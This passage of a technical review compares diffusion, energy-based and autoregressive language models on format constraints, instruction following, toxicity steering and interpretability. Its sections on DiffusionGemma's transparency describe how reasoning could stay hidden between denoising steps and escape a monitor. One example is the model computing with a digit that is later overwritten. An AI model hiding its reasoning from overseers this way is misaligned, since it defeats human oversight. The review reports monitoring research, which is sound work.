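GPT-2 did best on JSON but usually failed on the sentences. If the second word had to be "cat" and GPT-2 gave "cat" a low probability after its first word, it could keep adding letters to the first word until it reached the length limit. Constrained decoding blocked every illegal token, but the text never reached a valid ending. Diffinity avoided this problem by adjusting the whole sentence together.

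The results for LLaDA show that making a model obey a grammar can make its text less coherent. With DINGO, almost every sentence matched its pattern, but most were incoherent, even though LLaDA is a much stronger model than Plaid. Diffinity reduced quality less, with Plaid's fluency falling from 46.0 without constraints to 35.8, but it took two to three times as long as unconstrained generation.

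Ordinary classifier guidance failed almost completely on the same patterns. With the best of three trained classifiers, it produced no valid JSON, and only 2.27% of sentences matched their pattern. Guidance raised that classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6, but the text remained invalid. A trained classifier may work well enough for tone, which varies by degree, but be useless for a rule that a single wrong character breaks.

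GPT-2 also doesn't represent today's autoregressive models well. Kim and colleagues chose it because its abilities are close to Plaid's, which makes the comparison fair to both methods but little evidence about current systems. When Asaria and colleagues tested DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, both produced valid JSON every time.

### Following instructions

Most people control a language model by telling it what they want. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Google DeepMind reports the following scores.

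| Model and method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 97.2% | 95.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 98.7% | 97.8% |

With reasoning on, DiffusionGemma followed instructions about equally well whether or not it wrote left to right. Gemma 4 scored slightly higher, so the conversion to diffusion probably caused the small loss. With reasoning off, DiffusionGemma did slightly better when it wrote left to right.

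Smaller models show no consistent pattern either. Yang and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter models on IFEval in both modes. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion scored 69.4% from left to right and 68.9% by diffusion. Sigma scored 70.7% from left to right and 73.3% by diffusion, but its diffusion score fell to 69.0% with 32 denoising steps per block instead of 256. A second version of Sigma, trained without an extra rule that spreads out its token embeddings, scored 73.6% from left to right and 70.1% by diffusion.

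The gap is wider on tasks where a model must follow rules over a long interaction. In the Tau2 tests, a model acts as a customer service agent and must use tools and follow a company's policy.

| Tau2 test, with reasoning | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 71.5% | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Airline | 69.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Telecom | 28.1% | 33.8% | 43.0% |

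These scores also depend on reasoning and tool use, so they don't measure control alone. Even so, diffusion gave no advantage on any of the three tests.

LeCun's claim that autoregressive models are not controllable is hard to reconcile with this evidence, since Gemma 4 writes from left to right and follows nearly all of IFEval's instructions. The claim is more plausible if "controllable" means that developers can guarantee a property of the text, because a score of 98.7% is not a guarantee and IFEval covers only requirements that are easy to check. But constrained decoding can guarantee that a finished text has a valid format. When nobody can write a requirement as an exact rule, as with truth or harmlessness, diffusion models cannot guarantee it either.

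### Toxic text and refusals

Toxicity is one of these harder properties, because whether a sentence is abusive often depends on its context. Developers can reduce it in either kind of model through post-training or by steering with a classifier, but the classifier's mistakes limit how well steering works.

One comparison favours diffusion for steering. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) describes STAR-LDM, a model that plans a passage by diffusion and then writes it autoregressively. To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained a small classifier to guide the planning stage, then compared STAR-LDM with DExperts, which steers an autoregressive model at each token using specially trained language models. On 1,000 neutral prompts, STAR-LDM achieved a better balance between low toxicity and fluency across a range of guidance strengths. It also did better at steering text towards negative sentiment.

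This suggests that steering a plan before a model starts writing helps. It doesn't suggest that left-to-right writing makes text toxic, since STAR-LDM also writes left to right. An automatic tool scored the toxicity, so the result depends partly on how well that tool recognises abuse.

Post-training seems to affect refusals more than the method of generating text does. In Guo and Tan's test of invented names, post-training made Dream decline many more questions, but LLaDA showed no such change. Those refusals concerned missing knowledge, and neither that test nor IFEval measures how reliably a model declines harmful requests.

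### What can people read between denoising steps?

Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. This check is useful because an autoregressive model can't compute much between tokens. A diffusion model may run many denoising steps before it finishes any text, so more of its reasoning could stay hidden.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* at Google DeepMind, which developed the model. They first measured opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without an intermediate result that a person can read. A longer chain leaves more room for hidden step-by-step reasoning.

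For DiffusionGemma, the result depends on whether the states between denoising steps count as readable. The table gives upper limits for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can't read the states between steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle row is based on the model taking all 48 denoising steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so the hidden chain would typically be about a third as long.

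Each step passes to the next the canvas, which people can read, and the self-conditioning information, a numerical blend of the candidate tokens for each position. The blend could in principle carry information that no reader would notice, so Engels and colleagues tested how much of the blend the model needs.

At each position, the researchers kept the weights of only the most probable tokens and gave all the others equal weight, which removed any information in the differences among those others. Keeping either the eight most probable tokens or only those with a probability above 3% was enough to match the unmodified model's performance on mathematics, programming and science tests. On average, the model therefore doesn't depend on complicated hidden messages in the blend, though it might on particular problems.

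A short list of tokens helps a reader only if the tokens make sense. The researchers compared the intermediate tokens with the finished answers for 800 prompts from real conversations. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens were recognisable guesses even in the first steps: they matched the final token at the same position or within ten places of it, or had a similar meaning.

Keeping the top eight tokens made the result less readable, especially in later steps, when the model often gave one token almost all the probability and the other seven were mostly noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of these tokens carried hidden reasoning, and they acknowledge that the case for counting the states as readable is "not airtight".

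### Can a monitor tell what the model is doing?

Readable states matter mainly because they could help someone predict or explain what a model does. Engels and colleagues therefore gave the written reasoning and answers of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 to a monitor, another model that looks for specific information. In some tests, they changed the prompt, and the monitor had to detect how the change had influenced the answer. In others, the problems could be solved only by one of a few known methods, such as a certain theorem, and the monitor had to find evidence of one.

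The two models were about equally easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning in every test, which would normally make monitoring harder, so the similar scores are somewhat reassuring.

The tests leave out some important cases. Several tests were unusable because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the changed prompt. Another was meant to catch misbehaviour, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. The answers also spanned many canvases, which the model writes one after another, so monitoring might be harder when all the reasoning fits on a single 256-token canvas.

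### Reasoning out of order

Even when every intermediate token is readable, it can be hard to work out how a diffusion model reached its answer. The model may have settled the tokens in a different order from the one in which a person reads them in the finished text.

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and had it put the answer before the reasoning. At one early step, the model's predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The later words would sit in slightly different positions depending on the answer's length, so the canvas contained a mixture of two sentences. The model then settled on 9, which would be right if 400 counted. After it filled in the reasoning, it changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In other cases, it settled on a wrong answer too early and never corrected it.

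When generating code, the model often wrote the main logic first and later added variables and comments above it. It also predicted how long an answer would be before it had generated most of the words. When prompted to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that the text would end by about position 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens.

In the most worrying example, the researchers asked the model to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some attempts, the model first wrote the digit 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The digit was necessary for the calculation but never appeared in the finished text, so a monitor that read only the final output would have missed it.

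The intermediate steps could also make a diffusion model easier to understand. If the answer appeared in the first step and the justification over the next ten, a monitor could infer that the written reasoning had not produced the answer. An autoregressive model's written reasoning can also be misleading, but the model leaves no such record when its answer is determined internally before the reasoning is written. Nobody has yet shown that reading DiffusionGemma's intermediate tokens improves monitoring, and reading them at every step would make monitoring more expensive.

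Engels and colleagues warn that later models may be harder to read. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning information consists of blended token embeddings, which keeps it close to ordinary words. A different design might pass along numbers that have no connection to words. Larger canvases would allow longer reasoning before any text is final. Extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could also make the intermediate states less readable. The researchers want developers to repeat these tests on each new model to detect any decline in transparency.

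## What other alternatives to next-token generation exist?

LeCun wants to replace today's language models with a system that scores whole answers, searches for the best one, and predicts meanings instead of words. This is a different approach from diffusion. Researchers have built parts of it for text, with promising results in small models, but the main examples still write one token at a time. Other researchers keep left-to-right generation and change one thing about it, such as how far ahead the model predicts.

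### Scoring whole answers

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a way for machines to learn to reason and plan. In slides for a 2023 lecture at MIT, LeCun applied this proposal to chatbots. The system would first represent the meaning of a possible reply as a list of numbers, then adjust the numbers step by step to lower the values of several objective functions. One measures how well the reply does its task, and others, called guardrails, penalise faults such as falsehood or toxicity. An ordinary autoregressive decoder would then turn the final numbers into words.

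Minimising these costs doesn't guarantee true statements, despite the claim in the slides that it "gives guarantees". A guardrail against falsehood has to detect false statements, and a system that has never seen a person's birthday can't penalise the wrong date.

The total cost is an example of an energy, a number that is low when an answer fits the question and high when it doesn't. A standard formula turns energies into probabilities:

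p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here x is a whole answer, E(x) is its energy, and Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein* and only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 1 | 0.368 | 84.4% |
| Percy Shelley | 3 | 0.050 | 11.4% |
| Mary Wollstonecraft | 4 | 0.018 | 4.2% |

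Z is 0.436 in this example. A system can find the best answer by comparing energies without Z, but it needs Z to calculate exact probabilities, and real questions have far too many possible answers to add up. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this sum with those in an autoregressive model, which adds up only the possible next tokens at each step. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, calculating the probability of a ten-token answer one token at a time takes ten sums of 32,768 terms, while calculating it for the answer as a whole takes one sum of about 10⁴⁵ terms.

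Researchers accept this difficulty because scoring whole answers could avoid several alleged faults of left-to-right models. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation*, an early attempt, lists the need to choose a writing order in advance, exposure bias, and the lack of lookahead as faults.

### Energy-based models that write text

The best-known recent design computes an energy for one token at a time. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025), the model starts with a random guess at the probabilities of the next token. The network assigns an energy to this guess combined with the text so far. The model then changes the guess slightly to lower the energy, and repeats this until the guess settles.

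The model still generates text from left to right and can't erase a token. But it can use more steps on a difficult token, and the energy indicates how well its current prediction fits. The table compares its perplexity (lower is better) with that of an ordinary transformer.

| Model | Training-type text | GSM8K | SQuAD (reading) | Elementary mathematics | Matching brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
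| Ordinary transformer | 31.36 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 131.5 |
| Energy-Based Transformer | 33.43 | 43.3 | 53.1 | 72.6 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model did slightly worse than the ordinary transformer on text like its training data but better on three of the four other tests. Extra computation per token improved its perplexity by up to 29%, whereas the ordinary transformer could not use more computation on a token. Ordinary models can use extra computation by reasoning in writing, but Gladstone and colleagues found their models too small to benefit from that. The models were also too small to solve many of the problems, so these results show how well they predicted text, not how often they answered correctly.

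*Transformers Energized* reports that the energy-based models needed about 10 times as much computation as ordinary transformers to reach the same perplexity. Gladstone and colleagues expect the energy-based models to overtake ordinary transformers at larger sizes because they improve faster as they grow, but the largest one they tested had 800 million parameters.

In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) scaled slightly further, with models of 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their network adjusts a hidden list of numbers to lower its energy, then uses the result to help predict the next token. They trained it on three collections of text and compared it with GPT-style models on 19 tests. The table shows average accuracy.

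| Training text | Smallest GPT-style | Smallest energy-based | Largest GPT-style | Largest energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimbMix | 33.8% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| DCLM | 36.1% | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| FineWeb | 36.3% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 43.9% |

The advantage grew with model size, but some of it may come from extra computation. Pu and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, and lowering the energy takes additional computation for each token. In a separate comparison, they measured how many bits each model needed per byte of unfamiliar text. The energy-based model needed 1.35 on average, the GPT-style model 1.37, and a masked diffusion model 1.44, even though the diffusion model trained for twice as long.

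Larger versions are difficult to train because current software can't easily split this kind of training across several chips. Pu and colleagues leave the scoring of longer blocks of text to future work, so neither design tests LeCun's central idea of searching for a whole answer.

Searching for a low-energy answer helps only if low-energy answers are more likely to be correct. In an arithmetic experiment, *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.073 between a model's final energy and its error. Searching harder for a low energy would have done little to improve that model's accuracy.

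### Are autoregressive models already energy-based?

Whether a model scores tokens or whole answers may matter less than it seems. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proved that for answers up to a fixed maximum length, every energy-based model has an autoregressive counterpart that gives each answer the same probability, and vice versa.

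The *Frankenstein* example shows how the conversion works. Two answers begin with "Mary", and their values of exp(−E) add up to 0.386. Dividing by Z gives "Mary" a probability of 88.6% as the first word. After "Mary", the word "Shelley" has a probability of 0.368/0.386, or 95.3%. Writing one word at a time with these probabilities produces "Mary Shelley" 84.4% of the time, as before. In general,

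q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

Here s is the text so far and y is a possible next token. q is the autoregressive model's score for y, and r is the amount y adds to the whole answer's score, which is the negative of the answer's energy. V is the logarithm of a sum over every possible continuation after y. The model's score for the next token can therefore reflect everything that might follow, so a left-to-right model can look ahead in principle.

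Computing V directly would take time that grows exponentially with length. Training avoids this calculation because the best autoregressive model under teacher forcing is also the counterpart of the best energy-based model. Blondel and colleagues tested this on tiny artificial languages for which they could compute Z exactly. An autoregressive transformer and an energy-based one with two-way attention reached the same loss at nearly the same speed.

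The proof assumes that each model can represent any function and that training finds the best one. Real networks may not meet either assumption. An autoregressive network has to estimate V from the text so far, whereas an energy function can evaluate the finished answer. In the factoring example, an energy function can check the factors by multiplying them, though finding them may still take a long search.

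Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for these difficulties. They think failures such as those on the path-star task happen because the best solution is hard to reach, not because of the training objective itself. They also prove that if every next-token score is within ε of its ideal value, a standard measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities is at most 2Tε for answers of up to T tokens. This limit grows in proportion to length, not exponentially.

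Their account also shows that ordinary post-training already has an energy-based target. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its earlier version. Its ideal result is

p(x) ∝ p_old(x) × exp(R(x))

where R is the reward. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 20% and a reward of 2, and a bad one has a probability of 80% and no reward. The ideal result raises the good answer to 65%. The reward here scores the whole answer, yet the trained model still writes from left to right.

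Energy-based training can also reduce exposure bias in ordinary models. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) reports less exposure bias and better coherence on two language tasks. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate text that matches certain statistical features of the true continuations. This method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, without needing a reward or a checker, and it also improved perplexity.

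### Predicting meanings instead of words

The other part of LeCun's proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It represents the visible and hidden parts of an input as lists of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first. In a video, for example, it can predict that a car will turn without predicting every leaf in the background.

Training a model to minimise squared error causes a problem for text because one gap can have several good answers. Suppose "The soup was ___" continues with "hot" half the time and "cold" the other half, and the model represents these words as 1 and −1. The best prediction is then 0, which has an average squared error of 1, while always predicting "hot" has an average of 2. But 0 represents neither word. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of 50%.

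The network can also lower its error by giving "hot" and "cold" nearly the same representation, which loses the distinction between them. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) saw this happen when they trained a simple JEPA on text. They then compared its representations with those of BERT, the masked model, after training both on 3 million sentences.

| Test | JEPA | BERT | Chance |
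|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 50.0% | 81.9% | 50% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 33.3% | 59.7% | about 33% |

An image version with similar training remained stable. Dinh and Vo stress that a model that predicts a whole missing phrase at once faces the same averaging problem, so left-to-right prediction is not the cause. They tested only a JEPA that makes a single prediction. The design in LeCun's slides includes an extra variable that allows for several possible outcomes, so the result doesn't rule out his full design.

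The averaging problem also matters for models that predict units larger than a token. Large Concept Models, a 2024 design, treat a text as a series of sentence representations. CALM, a 2025 design, predicts representations that each stand for a few tokens. Both still work from left to right, but the larger units are meant to shorten the chain of predictions, which should leave fewer steps at which to go wrong. Each step then has to settle more of the text, however, and there are usually even more good options for the next sentence than for the next word, so the model has to choose among them instead of averaging them.

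Most attempts to use JEPA in language models also keep next-token prediction. LLM-JEPA trains a model to predict tokens and to represent matching texts, such as a description and the code that implements it, so that each representation can be predicted from the other. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, but needs naturally paired texts. VL-JEPA, which works with images and language, is closer to LeCun's chatbot design. According to *ER-JEPA* (2026), it predicts a representation of the text and decodes it into words only when needed.

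LeCun himself helped develop a version that doesn't need pairs. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, encourage a model's internal state to move in a nearly straight line as it reads a text. The training loss is

L = L_next + λ(1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s))

Here L_next is the usual next-token loss, and h_s, h_r and h_t are the internal states at three tokens in order. The added penalty is 0 if the state keeps moving in the same direction and 2 if it reverses. λ sets the penalty's weight and usually worked best between 0.01 and 0.08.

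Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On a dataset for turning English descriptions into search patterns, their method let the 1-billion-parameter model match ordinary fine-tuning with a sixteenth of the examples. They repeated the smaller dataset more often, so the method reduced the data needed but not the computation. It also improved accuracy on other datasets, including GSM8K. This is evidence that next-token training can leave out something useful, but the improved models still generate one token at a time.

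### Looking further ahead

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which addresses the alleged failure to plan. How much it helped small models varied a lot between puzzles.

Developers also use it for speed. *Your LLM Knows the Future*, from Apple, describes fine-tuning an existing model to draft several tokens at once. The fine-tuned model was nearly 5 times as fast on code and mathematics, and almost 2.5 times as fast on general chat and knowledge tasks. Quality stayed the same, so this use of the method doesn't make a model more truthful.

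Thankaraj and colleagues' Trelawney method, which copies later text to an earlier point between special markers, also helps on tasks other than the path-star task. In one test, models had to find groups of points in a network that can all reach one another, writing out each step of a standard algorithm. On the largest networks tested, accuracy rose from 27% with ordinary training to 47.6% with Trelawney, even though the model didn't write any later text first. On the next largest, accuracy rose from 57% to 70.6%.

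Users can also write the text between the markers themselves, which gives them some control. On the path-star task, the models succeeded when users supplied a correct later piece of the path. Users can therefore steer a model towards a chosen later point without diffusion, though the model needs examples of the markers in training.

### Deleting, rewriting and checking

Giving a model special tokens or actions for deleting text addresses LeCun's complaint that it can't take back a mistake. But Diab's small editing models rarely detected errors that looked plausible.

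A model can also rewrite its text without first detecting a mistake. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method by Karan and Du that works with an unchanged base model:

1. Pick a random position in the answer.
2. Discard everything from that position on and write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version or keep the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely the model finds each.
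4. Repeat.

Sampling from p(x)^α instead of p(x), with α above 1, favours answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. If a correct answer has a probability of 60%, a wrong one has 40%, and α is 4, the correct answer's probability rises to 84%. Karan and Du found that this method improved base models' reasoning without further training or a separate checker. However, it takes extra computation, and if a model assigns a popular misconception a higher probability than the truth, the method makes the misconception even more likely.

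A verifier can prevent this when it has an independent way to recognise errors. In mathematics, for example, the proof checker Lean can detect a faulty step, so the model can discard it and try again. Miranda suggests that if such systems recover from errors instead of failing as LeCun's formula predicts, the comparison that matters is between autoregressive systems with and without a verifier, not between autoregressive and energy-based models.

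Learned verifiers are less dependable than Lean, because a search can find answers that exploit their mistakes. Gladstone and colleagues try to avoid this by using the same network to generate answers and score them. When their model generated five candidates for each token and kept the one with the lowest energy, its perplexity improved by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% later. An energy function could in principle also score a biography, even though no program can check every fact in it. But if it learned from the same text as the model that wrote the biography, it would often lack the same facts.
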